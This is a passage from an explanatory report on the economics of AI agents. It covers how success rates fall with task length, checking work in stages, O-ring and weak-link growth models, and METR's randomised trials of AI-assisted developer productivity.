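Output rose by 62% among Safelite's hourly-paid fitters but by only 37% among those paid per windscreen, who had a reason to work hard from the start. Shaw and Lazear suggest that the hourly workers may have put in more effort over time, so the 37% figure is probably closer to the effect of skill alone.

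Fitting windscreens is a fairly simple job, and Shaw and Lazear expect learning in more complex jobs to be slower but to add more in total. Weiss found a similarly short learning curve among newly hired production workers, whose output rose quickly in the first months and did not noticeably improve after the sixth.

These curves also indicate how much instructions leave out. If a manual could have conveyed everything an experienced fitter knew, Safelite could have handed it out on the first day. Part of what the fitters learned was physical skill, so the comparison with office work is rough.

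If bookkeeping had the same 53% gain, accounts that take an experienced bookkeeper 4 hours would take a beginner 6.1 hours and cost $245. An agent that needed four hours of briefing every month would cost $196 in total, less than the beginner but more than the same person a year later. A trial that compares an agent with new staff can therefore be misleading for a job that people usually hold for years.

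Pay for individual hourly workers at Safelite did not rise over the first 19 months, so the company kept the benefit of their learning. An employer who replaces such workers with an agent that doesn't learn gives up that benefit.

### How success falls with the length of a task

The joinery's agent succeeds on 70% of four-hour tasks, but it would probably do worse on longer ones. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a simple rule for how much worse. It fitted METR's results on software and research tasks reasonably well:

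success = 2^(−t/T)

Here t is the length of the task in human working time, and T is the agent's 50% time horizon. The rule follows if the agent has the same chance of a fatal mistake in every minute of the work, measured in human time. Doubling the length of a task then squares the chance of success, so an agent with a 50% chance of completing one day's work has a 25% chance of completing two days' work.

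The rule implies that high reliability is possible only on short tasks. An agent succeeds 80% of the time on tasks about a third as long as its 50% horizon, 90% of the time on tasks about a seventh as long, and 99% of the time on tasks about a seventieth as long. An agent with an eight-hour horizon would be 99% reliable only on tasks of about seven minutes or less.

The rule also gives the longest task worth handing over. Suppose the work costs w per hour when a person does it, and the agent's running cost for the same amount of work is a. If checking and briefing are free, the agent needs 2^(t/T) attempts on average, so it is cheaper when

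a × t × 2^(t/T) < w × t

which gives a break-even length of

t = T × log₂(w/a)

At the joinery, the wage cost is 32 times the running cost ($160 against $5). Since 32 is 2⁵, the break-even length is 5T. A 70% success rate at four hours implies T is about 7.8 hours, so the agent would break even on a task of about 39 hours.

At that length, however, only one run in 32 would succeed. Paying a person to check 31 bad sets of accounts for each good one would cost too much, so the result makes sense only where checks are automatic, as with some software. If checking takes an eighth as long as doing the work, as in the accounts example, the cost ratio falls from 32 to 6.4 and the break-even length falls to about 2.7T, or 21 hours. Briefing reduces the break-even length further.

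Lower prices help less than greater reliability. If checking is free, halving the running cost raises the break-even length from 5T to 6T, while doubling T doubles it. Stakenborg (2026) draws the same conclusion in *Agent Economics* from a cost model based on Ord's rule. But price and reliability may be connected. Ord points out in *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* that METR's charts show how long a task agents can do, but not what it costs. If developers achieve longer horizons partly by spending more on each hour of work, the ratio w/a falls as T rises, which offsets some of the benefit.

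### Does the risk of failure fall during a task?

People seem to become less likely to fail once they are well into a task. Gus Hamilton tested whether agents do too, by adding a second parameter to Ord's rule:

success = 2^(−(t/T)^k)

If k is 1, this is Ord's rule. If k is below 1, the failure rate falls as the task goes on, and if k is above 1, it rises. Hamilton estimated k to be below 1 for every model, mostly between 0.6 and 0.9, and about 0.37 for people.

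In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, Ord accepted in February 2026 that Hamilton was probably right. This fits an earlier result from METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which found that 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than 50% horizons. A constant failure rate would make them only 3.1 times shorter, while Hamilton's formula matches the measured gap when k is between about 0.63 and 0.82.

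The table shows what each value of k implies for workers with the same 50% horizon.

| Length of task | k = 1 (Ord's rule) | k = 0.6 (Ord's summary for AI agents) | k = 0.37 (people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One tenth of T | 93% | 84% | 74% |
| T | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 2T | 25% | 35% | 41% |
| 5T | 3% | 16% | 28% |

A low k raises an agent's chance of success on long tasks but lowers it on short ones. At the joinery's cost ratio of 32, the break-even length with free checking would rise from 5T to almost 15T. But an agent with an eight-hour horizon would be 99% reliable only on tasks of about 25 seconds, compared with seven minutes under Ord's rule. METR's curve fits the data slightly better than Hamilton's and gives a 99% horizon about 20 times as long. Ord concludes that horizons at this level of reliability are deeply uncertain. An employer who needs 99% reliability should test the agent on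 the actual task, because a published 50% horizon is a poor guide to performance at that level.

The curves also do not show that an agent becomes less likely to fail as it works, because a mix of easy and hard tasks can produce the same pattern. Suppose half of an employer's tasks are easy, with a 50% horizon of 16 hours, and half are hard, with a horizon of one hour, and the failure rate is constant within each task. Overall, the agent succeeds on 58% of two-hour tasks, so Ord's rule would predict 34% at four hours. The agent would in fact succeed on 45%, because nearly all the successes at that length come from easy tasks. Ord raised this possibility in a footnote to the original proposal.

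Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that no amount of data in curves like METR's or Hamilton's can distinguish the two explanations. Running the same task several times gives more information. An agent that succeeds half the time should succeed twice in a row on a quarter of tasks if tasks of the same length are all equally hard, but on half of them if it always solves half the tasks and never the others. Zhao uses the agreement between runs to estimate how much tasks differ in difficulty, and then how much remains to be explained by k.

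Zhao found no evidence in METR's data that the failure rate falls during a task. Some results suggested that it rises for the strongest models, including all five in the older set of results and three of the five in the newer set that Zhao could test with runs from separate batches. When Zhao used only tasks on which METR had timed people, the results did not suggest a rise for any of the ten strongest models in the newer set.

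These results depend on the first hour of a long task being as hard as a one-hour task. Zhao tested this with chains of simple arithmetic in which each step used the previous answer. Qwen3-8B got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs when they were the whole task, but in only 573 when they were the first half of a 48-step task. Another model, gpt-oss-20b, showed a larger drop on longer chains. The biggest cause was probably the longer lists of numbers in the instructions. These are small models on an artificial task, but they show that making a task longer can make its early steps harder.

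The evidence therefore favours Hamilton's curve over Ord's for a mixed set of tasks, but does not settle what happens within a single task. An employer planning a year of varied work can expect more success on long tasks than Ord's rule predicts, but has no good reason to trust an agent more halfway through a task than at the start.

A task's length may also be a proxy for its difficulty. *Task duration as a Bradley–Terry score* treats length as something like a chess rating for the task, and reports that this explains the data about as well as assuming a constant failure rate. On that view, dividing a task into shorter parts helps only if the parts are easier.

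### Checking in stages or only at the end

When Zhao gave the model the second half of the arithmetic as a separate task, starting from the correct halfway value, its error rate fell back to that of a short task. Employers can do something similar by checking a long job in stages.

Under Ord's rule, an agent with an eight-hour horizon needs 32 attempts on average to finish a 40-hour job in one go. If the employer checks the work after every eight hours, each of the five stages needs two attempts on average, so the agent does twice the work of a single clean run. The employer has to make about ten checks, one per attempt. This works only if the employer can recognise a correct result at each stage.

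Checks take time, though, and sometimes it is cheaper to have fewer of them. Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026), in *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*, model a job as a fixed sequence of steps. AI can do several consecutive steps as a *chain*, and a person checks only the last one. If the check fails, the AI starts the chain again. With success rates q₁, q₂ and so on, the average human time is

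time to prompt and check the last step / (q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ)

A longer chain of steps is more likely to fail but needs no extra checks. One example has three steps and gives all times in the same unit.

| Step | Time for a person | Time to prompt and check AI once | AI success rate | Average time if AI does this step alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 25 | 25 | 95% | 26.3 |
| Second | 6 | 3.5 | 30% | 11.7 |
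| Third | 8 | 4 | 90% | 4.4 |

If each step is assigned separately, a person should do the first two and AI the third, for a total of 35.4. If AI does all three as a chain, the total falls to 4 / (0.95 × 0.3 × 0.9) = 15.6. The AI does the second step even though it fails 70% of the time, because giving that step to a person would break the chain and require someone to do or check the labor-intensive first step.

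The order of the steps also matters. In another example, a job has two steps that suit AI fairly well and two that don't. If suitable and unsuitable steps alternate, the firm does best to use no AI at all, and the job takes 28 units of time. If the two suitable steps are next to each other, AI can do them as a chain, and the total falls to 24.2. A job's share of suitable tasks is therefore a poor guide to how much of it an employer will hand over.

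Demirer and colleagues looked for this pattern in real work. They combined human ratings of what AI can do with Anthropic's data on what people use it for. They took the order of steps from a catalogue of business processes documented by practitioners, and also had a language model order each occupation's tasks. AI tended to do consecutive steps more often than expected by chance. It was also more likely to do a given kind of step when it did the neighbouring ones, and it did less of the work where suitable steps were scattered.

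These findings fit the model but don't prove that saving on checks is the reason. Another possible reason is that neighbouring steps often use the same files and software, so an office that has connected an agent to one step can easily use it for the next.

Two assumptions limit how far the result applies to a job like the joinery's. The first is that checking the last step reveals mistakes in the earlier ones. But accounts still balance when the timber is entered in the wrong place, so someone who checked only the final accounts would miss the mistake. The second is that a failed chain may succeed next time. If the second step fails because nobody has told the agent a rule it needs, every retry will fail too until the employer supplies the rule or gives that step to a person.

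### How one weak step affects a person's job

When a person has to keep one step, the rest of the job may become more or less valuable. Economists often analyse this with a model from Kremer (1993), in *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development*, which describes production in which a mistake in any of several tasks can spoil the result. The name refers to the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle *Challenger*. In its simplest form, the value of the output is the product of the quality of every task:

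output = q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ

In Kremer's O-ring model, if the quality of one task is near zero, good work on the others is worth almost nothing. As the other tasks improve, doing the remaining one well becomes more valuable. Kremer used the model to explain why highly skilled people tend to work together and why wages rise steeply with skill.

Gans and Goldfarb (2026), in *O-Ring Automation*, apply it to machines. *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?* sets out their model in detail. A worker divides a fixed number of hours among n tasks, and the quality of each task is proportional to the time spent on it. When a machine takes over some tasks, the worker has more time for the rest. If the machine takes over k tasks, output changes by a factor of

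(machine quality / original human quality)^k × (n / (n − k))^(n − k)

The table works this out for someone who divides an eight-hour day equally among four tasks.

| Tasks automated | Hours for each remaining task | Output if the machine matches the person's original quality | Lowest machine quality that doesn't reduce output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 | 2.4 times | 42% of the person's |
| 2 | 4 | 4 times | 50% |
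| 3 | 8 | 4 times | 63% |

When a person divides their time among four tasks, automating one raises output even if the machine is only half as good as the person, because the person has more time to do the other three well. But automating a third task adds nothing if the machine only matches the person's original quality. By then the person has twice as long for each remaining task and does it twice as well, so handing one to the machine halves its quality and cancels the gain from spending more time on the last task. The benefit of automating a task therefore depends on which others the firm has already automated. Gans and Goldfarb find that firms may need to automate several tasks together, even if machines improve gradually.

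They also find that a worker's income can rise when machines take over part of the job, because the remaining tasks become the bottleneck for a more valuable product. Gans's *The Last Ten Per Cent* gives the examples of a lawyer who spends less time reviewing documents and more on strategy, and a radiologist who has more time for difficult diagnoses.

This depends on whether extra time improves the work that is left. In the model, twice the time always produces twice the quality. That may be roughly true of a legal strategy, up to a point, but it is clearly untrue of answering the phone. If AI takes over the joinery's books but is too slow for callers, the bookkeeper has all day to answer the phone, which needed only part of the day, and the callers hardly benefit. Someone still has to answer the phone, but having more time for it doesn't make that person much more valuable. The owner may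 combine the phone with other duties or hire someone cheaper to answer it.

The number of tasks in a job also matters. *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?* argues that a firm has much more reason to spend $10 million automating a task when it is the last one left in a job than when 19 others still need a person, because the firm saves the whole wage only when no task needs a person. That puts jobs with one main task, such as long-haul truck driving, at greater risk than their current use of AI suggests. It also means that workers whose jobs depend on one step that AI does badly could become more valuable for years, then quickly lose that value once AI can do the step.

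Gans describes a less secure gain for bookkeepers. If software takes over routine entries, an accounting clerk is left with exceptions, problem-solving and clients. The job then demands more expertise, so fewer people qualify for it and those who do may earn more. But there is also less work, so firms may employ fewer clerks.

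## How much would these limits hold back the whole economy?

How much AI's limits hold back the whole economy depends on how much work they prevent AI from doing and how heavily the rest of the economy relies on that work. The simplest estimates account only for the amount of work.

### The cost-share rule

If a task becomes slightly cheaper, the economy's productivity rises by roughly

productivity gain = share of all costs affected × saving on those costs

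*Total factor productivity* (TFP) is output relative to the labour and capital that go into it. Under Hulten's theorem, if bookkeeping makes up 0.5% of an economy's costs and AI makes it 20% cheaper, TFP rises by 0.1%.

The economist Daron Acemoglu used the rule in *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, which he circulated in 2024 and published in 2025, to estimate AI's effect over ten years. The calculation is approximately

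19.9% × 23% × 27% × 57% = 0.7%

Acemoglu assumed that within ten years firms would find it profitable to use AI on only 23% of the tasks it could affect, or 4.6% of all tasks. On those tasks, AI would save 27% of labour costs, which make up about 57% of total costs. Together, these figures imply a saving of about 0.7% of costs across the economy. The published paper gives a slightly lower ceiling of 0.66%. GDP would rise by about 1%, according to MIT Sloan, the business school of Acemoglu's university.

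Two of these inputs depend on what AI could do when they were estimated. The 27% saving is an average from two experiments with early language models, which helped people write documents and answer customers. The 23% comes from a study of computer vision. Both now look too low for agents that carry out a whole task. The study of Perplexity's agent, for example, estimated a time saving of very roughly 87%.

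*Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2025) repeated the calculation with newer evidence from experiments in which people did consulting, data analysis and management tasks with AI models of different ages. Each year of model progress reduced the time per task by 8%. The paper projects an average productivity gain of 175.1% per task and omits Acemoglu's 23% cut. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), a working paper from Anthropic's research institute, applies the same rule to three scenarios for 2030. The table includes the middle scenario, in which AI affects 30% of tasks and people use it for those tasks 40% of the time.

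| Estimate | Share of tasks done with AI | Gain on each task | Labour share | Gain in productivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | 4.6% | 27% saving in labour cost | 57% | 0.7% in ten years |
| *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* | 19.9% | 175.1% more output per hour | 57% | 20% in ten years |
| Korinek and colleagues, middle scenario | 12% | 36% lower cost | 60% | 3% by 2030 |

The 20% estimate is probably too high, even if its inputs are right, because the rule is accurate only for small changes. Raising output per hour by 175.1% makes a task 64% cheaper, and putting that saving into the rule gives a gain of only 7%. The true figure depends on how far firms and customers shift their spending toward the cheaper work, which the rule leaves out.

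Korinek and colleagues avoid this problem by solving their model exactly. They find that GDP in 2030 would be 1.6% higher than without AI in their modest scenario, 8.3% higher in the middle one and 32% higher in the extreme one, where AI does almost half of today's cognitive work. GDP rises more than productivity mainly because firms also invest in more capital. The researchers attach no probabilities to the scenarios.

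Part of Acemoglu's argument still holds despite AI's progress. He also warned that the early evidence came from tasks that are easy to learn. In harder tasks, the right decision depends on context, and there is often no objective measure of success. Much of the work that AI finds difficult because of weak memory and generalisation is of this harder kind, such as judging which of the joinery's customers will pay late.

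### When tasks depend on one another

Under the cost-share rule, a saving on one task is equally useful whatever happens to the others. But if AI designs kitchens for free and the joinery still has only two fitters, the joinery can't sell many more kitchens. The *elasticity of substitution*, written σ, measures how easily more of one task's output can make up for less of another's. If σ is zero, the tasks have to be done in fixed proportions. If σ is anywhere below one, every task is essential, so total output stays finite even when the output of some tasks is unlimited.

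Aghion, Jones and Jones used this idea in 2019 to study AI and growth. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, develop it further and call the tasks that hold back output "weak links". It is the economy-wide counterpart of the O-ring models of a single firm. If all tasks have equal weight, total output is

Y = (average of Yᵢ^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))

where Yᵢ is the output of task i. At σ = ½ both powers equal −1. Suppose AI multiplies output by z on a share s of the tasks, while people put the same effort as before into the rest. Total output then rises by a factor of

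1 / ((1 − s) + s/z)

This is Amdahl's law again, applied to tasks instead of the stages of a computation. If AI makes half the tasks ten times as productive, total output rises by a factor of only 1.8. As z grows without limit, the factor approaches 1/(1 − s), so unlimited output on half the tasks doubles total output, and unlimited output on nine tenths of them raises it tenfold.

The next table shows how these results change with the elasticity.

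| Elasticity | Half the tasks unlimited | Nine tenths unlimited | Half the tasks 10 times as productive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.19× | 1.78× | 1.19× |
| 0.3 | 1.35× | 2.68× | 1.34× |
| 0.5 | 2× | 10× | 1.82× |
| 0.75 | 8× | 1,000× | 2.55× |
| 1 | Unlimited | Unlimited | 3.16× |

If the elasticity of substitution between tasks is 0.3 or less, a tenfold improvement on half the tasks raises output almost as much as an unlimited improvement would. After that, further large gains require extending AI to more tasks.

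Jones and Tonetti apply the formula using each task's share of costs instead of counting tasks. Software makes up about 2% of US GDP, so unlimited free software would raise GDP by about 2% at an elasticity of one half. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) reports a larger example from Charles Jones's article in the *Journal of Economic Perspectives*. If AI replaced all cognitive labour, and that labour made up half of all inputs, GDP would rise by 19%. That figure implies an elasticity of 0.2, whereas GDP would double at an elasticity of one half.

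The 2% in the software example is a good estimate only for the tasks that software does today. If software were free, firms would also use it for work that people now do, which would increase s. The 2% is therefore a poor forecast of what very capable programming agents would add.

### Moving people to the remaining work

These calculations leave the replaced workers idle. If AI takes over half the tasks, the people who did them could move to the other half. With equally productive workers and an even spread of effort, Jones and Tonetti's model implies that unlimited output on a share s of tasks would then raise total output by a factor of

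(1 / (1 − s))^(1/(1−σ))

Suppose the elasticity of substitution between tasks is one half. If replaced workers move to the remaining tasks, automating half the tasks raises output fourfold, rather than the twofold rise if they did nothing. Output doubles because half the tasks no longer limit it, then doubles again because twice as many people work on each remaining task. Automating nine tenths of tasks raises output a hundredfold instead of tenfold. Even at an elasticity of 0.2, automating half the tasks would raise output by 138%, compared with 19% if the replaced workers did nothing.

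Moving workers between tasks also helps if AI makes people more productive without replacing them. In the example where people become ten times as productive at half the tasks, output rises by a factor of 2.3 instead of 1.8 if they shift toward the slower half.

In practice, changing occupations is hard. An accountant can't take over an electrician's work next week, and may never do it as well. Korinek and colleagues account for this by making it harder for displaced office workers to find jobs in other occupations. In their extreme scenario, nearly one in five cognitive workers is unemployed in 2030, and cognitive wages are 11.5% lower than they would be without AI, while other wages are 34% higher. The wage gap gives people a strong reason to retrain, but output depends on how many have done so.

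### Where memory, speed and generalisation enter

None of these models has a separate term for memory, speed or generalisation, but each limit can be represented through s and z. Memory and generalisation mainly affect s, because work stays with people if an agent can't learn a firm's unwritten rules or use its unusual software. Speed affects z, because a faster agent produces more in a day, and also s, because a slow one can't answer the phone or react to a moving forklift. Poor memory can also lower z, since an agent that needs a long briefing every month can still do the accounts but is less productive at them.

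Suppose AI can do 40% of tasks and makes them five times as productive. The table uses an elasticity of one half and holds effort on the other tasks fixed.

| Change | Share of tasks | Productivity on them | Total output |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40% | 5× | 1.47× |
| AI twice as productive on the same tasks | 40% | 10× | 1.56× |
| AI unlimited on the same tasks | 40% | Unlimited | 1.67× |
| Better memory or generalisation adds tasks | 50% | 5× | 1.67× |
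| AI twice as productive, with some real-time tasks added | 45% | 10× | 1.68× |

Raising the share of tasks AI can do by ten percentage points is worth as much here as unlimited productivity on the tasks it could already do. Greater speed is worth much more when it lets AI do new tasks than when it only finishes existing ones sooner.

The same formula implies that a given gap matters more as AI improves. If AI does half of all tasks perfectly, extending it to another 5% of tasks raises output by 11%. If it already does 90%, extending it to another 5% doubles output. Poor memory for one firm's habits may therefore reduce output only a little today, but a great deal once AI can do nearly everything else.

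US history gives some support to the idea that the share of tasks matters most. Jones and Tonetti estimate that at least 87% of productivity growth in the private business sector between 1950 and 2023 would have disappeared if firms had kept improving their machines but had never used them for new tasks. The estimate is shaky, because ChatGPT's Deep Research tool judged which tasks were automated in each decade. It also depends on the elasticity, falling to 57% at 0.1.

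### How quickly the bottlenecks disappear

The share of tasks that are automated changes over time, so Jones and Tonetti also simulate the future. In their model, automation produces more ideas, which improve machines and lead to further automation. Growth speeds up, but the tasks that still need people slow the acceleration.

They consider two cases. In the first, machines across the economy improve at the historical rate for private business, and incomes in 2060 are only 13% higher than they would be with constant growth. In the second, every machine improves as fast as those in the computer industry have. Growth in this case approaches 10% a year by 2040 in the March 2026 version of the paper, but Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, a talk given that May, puts it at 13%. The estimate rose by about a third in roughly five weeks, which is a reason to pay more attention to the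 mechanism than to the exact numbers.

Jones and Tonetti also vary whether AI ever takes over the last few tasks. If AI eventually does everything, growth explodes. If 3% of tasks always need people, growth eventually falls to about 0.5% a year, the rate at which they assume people get better at their work. But in the case based on private business, the two paths are almost the same for 75 years. How quickly AI takes over the earlier tasks therefore matters more this century than whether it ever overcomes its last limits.

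Their examples of work that people may keep for decades include helping a patient with dementia through a confused night, rewiring a renovated building, teaching a kindergarten class and negotiating a delicate deal. Helping the patient requires quick reactions and knowledge of that person, while rewiring the building requires adapting to whatever is behind the walls. Better memory and generalisation alone would not be enough, because robots' physical abilities also matter.

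AI's skill at mathematics could raise growth by speeding up research, even if AI remained poor at ordinary jobs. Benjamin Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, finds that the same quantities matter in research: the share of tasks AI does, its productivity at them and the strength of the bottlenecks. A system that proves theorems quickly can't speed up a clinical trial in the same way. In Korinek and colleagues' extreme scenario, AI's help with research raises the stock of ideas by only 0.6% by 2030. They consider this a lower bound, since their model leaves out some of the feedback between research and automation. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) describes another growth model, in which output can explode despite bottlenecks if automation advances fast enough.

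### Models with fewer lasting bottlenecks

Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) is a simulation that connects investment in AI to its effect on the economy. It works in a loop:

1. Spending on chips and research increases *effective compute*, which is computing power adjusted for better algorithms.
2. More effective compute lets AI do a larger share of tasks, and do more of each one.
3. Automation raises output, and part of that output pays for more chips and research.

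The second step contains both s and z. GATE's users can change how strongly tasks depend on one another, how much computing power full automation requires, and how costly it is to expand quickly. They can also include a resource such as land, which remains scarce even when AI does all the work. For displaced workers, they can choose only between two extremes, in which all of them either move smoothly to the remaining tasks or leave the labour force for good.

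In GATE, a bottleneck can be temporary. If AI can't yet do the joinery's payroll, the model treats this as a shortage of effective compute, which investment will eventually remove. Critics of AI's generalisation dispute that more compute will be enough. The model also leaves out the availability and quality of data, and it doesn't distinguish between manual and cognitive tasks. If a firm's unwritten rules never become data, or if learning from experience requires a new method, a larger computing budget may not enable AI to do that work as soon as the model predicts. GATE is therefore more useful for comparing assumptions than as evidence that growth will be fast.

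Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, starts from a world where AI can do all economically valuable work, given enough computing power. He distinguishes *bottleneck work*, which the economy needs if growth is to continue unhindered, from *supplementary work*, which it doesn't. As computing power grows, the economy automates all the bottleneck work, but may leave some supplementary work entirely to people. Output then takes the form

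output = a × computing power + b × labour

where a and b are constants. More computing power raises output even if the number of workers stays the same, so people's remaining jobs don't hold back growth. Suppose the two terms are equal at first, and labour receives half of all income. After a tenfold increase in computing power, its share is 1/11, or 9%. Labour's share eventually approaches zero, although people still earn wages, which settle at the cost of the computing power that would replace them.

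Restrepo thinks that much of today's work may never be automated, because computing power would be worth more if used for more important things (quoted in Fortune, 2026). His view contradicts the assumption in Jones and Tonetti's model that every task is essential. A live concert or a chat with a shopkeeper may always need a person, but a lack of concerts or chats probably wouldn't stop a factory from expanding.

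The model assumes that AI has overcome today's limits, though, so it can't show that they are harmless. It does show that how much they hold back the economy depends on which work they affect. Poor memory could slow the whole economy if it prevented AI from running power stations, but growth could continue if it only made AI a worse dinner companion.

Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) makes a related objection, that the elasticity of substitution between human and machine work stops mattering once the remaining bottlenecks are things like energy. The author expects robots that can do general work as well as a typical person by around 2030, and growth of at least 30% a year by 2040. The logic is sound, but the conclusion depends on robots arriving by about that date. The author infers the date partly from AI's progress on cognitive tasks, and progress in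 one field has often failed to carry over to another.

### Redesigning work around the gaps

Firms can get around some limits by rearranging the work, without waiting for AI to improve. Suppose the joinery's agent is too slow to answer suppliers who ring about unpaid invoices. The owner could set up a web page showing suppliers when each payment will arrive, which would stop most of the calls. The owner could also require a job number on every timber order, so that the agent doesn't have to remember which kitchen the wood was for.

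In Jones and Tonetti's model, such changes count as new procedures for an old task. Tilling the soil, for example, is one task that farmers have done by hand, with an ox and with a tractor. At an elasticity of one half, a redesign that cuts the share of tasks that need people from 10% to 5% raises the limit from 10 to 20 times the original level of output, even if AI does not improve.

Firms can also redesign jobs around AI. In the model by Demirer and colleagues, AI does chains of consecutive steps, and firms combine the remaining steps into new jobs. The model implies that some gains arrive only when AI becomes reliable enough to make longer chains worthwhile. The economy might therefore gain little from several improvements in memory and then a lot from the next one.

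Electrification shows that redesign works but can be slow. Many factories first replaced a steam engine with a large electric motor and kept the old shafts and belts. They gained more when they gave each machine its own motor and arranged the building around the flow of work. Rinehart (2026), in testimony to the US Senate's banking committee, cites the economic historian Paul David, who called the factory built around electric power "a long-delayed and far from automatic business". The transition wasn't complete until the 1940s. Software is quicker to change than a factory, and AI can help with the redesign, so firms may adapt faster this time.

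Some work is hard to redesign because the customer is paying for the difficult part. A care home can't ask a frightened resident to fill in a web form. If the joinery standardised its kitchens, an agent could handle them more easily, but customers who wanted something unusual would go elsewhere.

### What the disagreement depends on

In *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, Coey (2026) attributes much of the gap between economists and AI researchers to their differing views on weak links. The models also differ on several other points.

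| Assumption | Values in the models | What is known |
|---|---|---|
| Share of tasks AI can do | From about 5% in ten years to all bottleneck work | Tests cover mainly self-contained digital tasks |
| Gain on each task | From a 27% saving in labour cost to unlimited output | Large time savings on some tasks, with few measurements across whole jobs |
| Elasticity between tasks | 0.2, 0.3 or 0.5 | Probably below one, but estimates vary widely |
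| Movement of displaced workers | None, slow or immediate | Changing occupation is often difficult |
| Tasks that always need people | None, 3%, or only supplementary work | Unknown |

The evidence is most direct for the elasticity between tasks, though economists still have to infer it. Jones and Tonetti start with studies of how easily firms substitute capital for labour. The average elasticity in these studies is 0.3 according to one analysis of many of them, while two recent papers give 0.4 to 0.5 and 0.5 to 0.7. The elasticity between tasks should be lower than these figures, because they capture two responses to high wages: firms automate more tasks, and they change how much of each task they do. Korinek and colleagues choose 0.5, a value originally estimated for three broad groups of occupations, and note that other estimates based on occupations exceed one.

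As computing became vastly cheaper, the share of US business income that went to computers and related technology fell from about 4.3% around 2000 to 3.0%. If firms could easily substitute computing for other inputs, they should have bought so much more of it that the share rose. The fall supports an elasticity below one for the computers of the past 25 years. It is weaker evidence about AI that can take on new kinds of task, because those tasks would add to s.

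Even with a precise elasticity, economists couldn't estimate how much poor memory or slow responses hold back the economy without knowing what share of wages pays for work that AI fails at for each reason, and how much of that work firms could redesign. None of these models includes either figure. Existing benchmarks can't supply them either, since most record whether an agent failed at a task but not whether better memory would have let it succeed.

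## What does use in firms show about which limit matters most?

In the best-known trial of people using AI in their own work, experienced programmers working on code they knew well took longer with AI than without it.

### METR's 2025 trial

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes a randomised trial that METR ran with 16 developers. The developers chose 246 tasks, averaging two hours each, from open-source projects (programs whose code anyone can read and help improve) that they had worked on for an average of five years. The projects averaged 1.1 million lines of code. A simulated coin toss decided whether the developers could use AI on each task. When AI was allowed, most used Cursor, a code editor with AI features, with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

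| Source of the estimate | Change in time when AI was allowed |
|---|---|
| Developers, before the tasks | 24% less |
| Economists | 39% less |
| Machine-learning experts | 38% less |
| Developers, after the study | 20% less |
| Measured result | 19% more |

Allowing for the margin of error, the developers took between 2% and 39% more time with AI. They still believed afterwards it had made them faster, and 69% kept using Cursor when the study ended. Heavy use of a tool is therefore weak evidence that it saves time.

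Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible causes and found evidence for five: the developers expected too much of AI, they already knew the code well, the projects were large and complex, AI's output was unreliable, and AI lacked unwritten knowledge of the code. One developer knew that a line had to stay for compatibility with older versions, but found this kind of knowledge very hard to explain to a model. Another compared AI to a new contributor who makes edits in the wrong place.

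The evidence on unwritten knowledge consists of comments like these, and the researchers did not estimate how much of the 19% slowdown came from AI lacking that knowledge. They have somewhat better evidence that familiarity mattered. AI slowed developers more on kinds of task they had done before, and one developer said it saved three hours on a feature they had never used. AI's lack of the experts' knowledge of the code could explain this, but experts also have less to gain from any kind of help, which could explain it too.

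Slow responses explain little of the 19% increase in task time. In screen recordings, developers spent about 4% of their time waiting for AI. If they had not waited, tasks would still have taken about 14% longer than without AI (1.19 × 0.96 = 1.14). The 4% figure may understate the time lost to delay, because developers were also idle somewhat more often when they could use AI.

The developers lost more time to unreliable output. They accepted fewer than 44% of AI's suggestions and spent about 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up what it wrote. One spent at least an hour trying to solve a problem with AI, then threw the changes away and did the work by hand. Some of these failures may have happened because the model lacked information about the project's conventions, in which case missing knowledge caused some of the unreliable output.

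### The 2026 follow-up

METR (2026) began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools. The trial had 57 developers, ten of them from the first trial, and more than 800 tasks.

| Group | Change in time when AI was allowed | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| First trial | 19% more | 2% more to 39% more |
| Second trial, returning developers | 18% less | 38% less to 9% more |
| Second trial, new developers | 4% less | 15% less to 9% more |

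METR considers these results unreliable, mainly because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. One avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but would take 20 hours by hand. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably put off more people.

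Holding back tasks can hide most of the benefit. Suppose AI saves 4% of the time on the tasks a developer submits, but would save 50% on another fifth of the work, which the developer holds back. The true saving is then

0.8 × 4% + 0.2 × 50% = 13.2%

The first trial may have had the same problem to a lesser degree. In *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study*, a participant reports withholding important or daunting tasks, as well as large, open-ended ones where AI might have helped more.

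Agents also made it harder to measure how long tasks took, because some developers worked on something else while an agent was running. METR thinks AI probably sped developers up more by early 2026 than a year earlier, but says the trial is only very weak evidence of the size of the increase.

The change among the returning developers is still relevant to the dispute over memory. They presumably knew their projects at least as well as before, and the tools still lacked years of experience with the code. If that missing knowledge had set a fixed limit, better models and harnesses should not have helped much. But the evidence is inconclusive because it comes from ten people and has a wide margin of error. Newer agents may also have got better at finding the relevant knowledge in the code.

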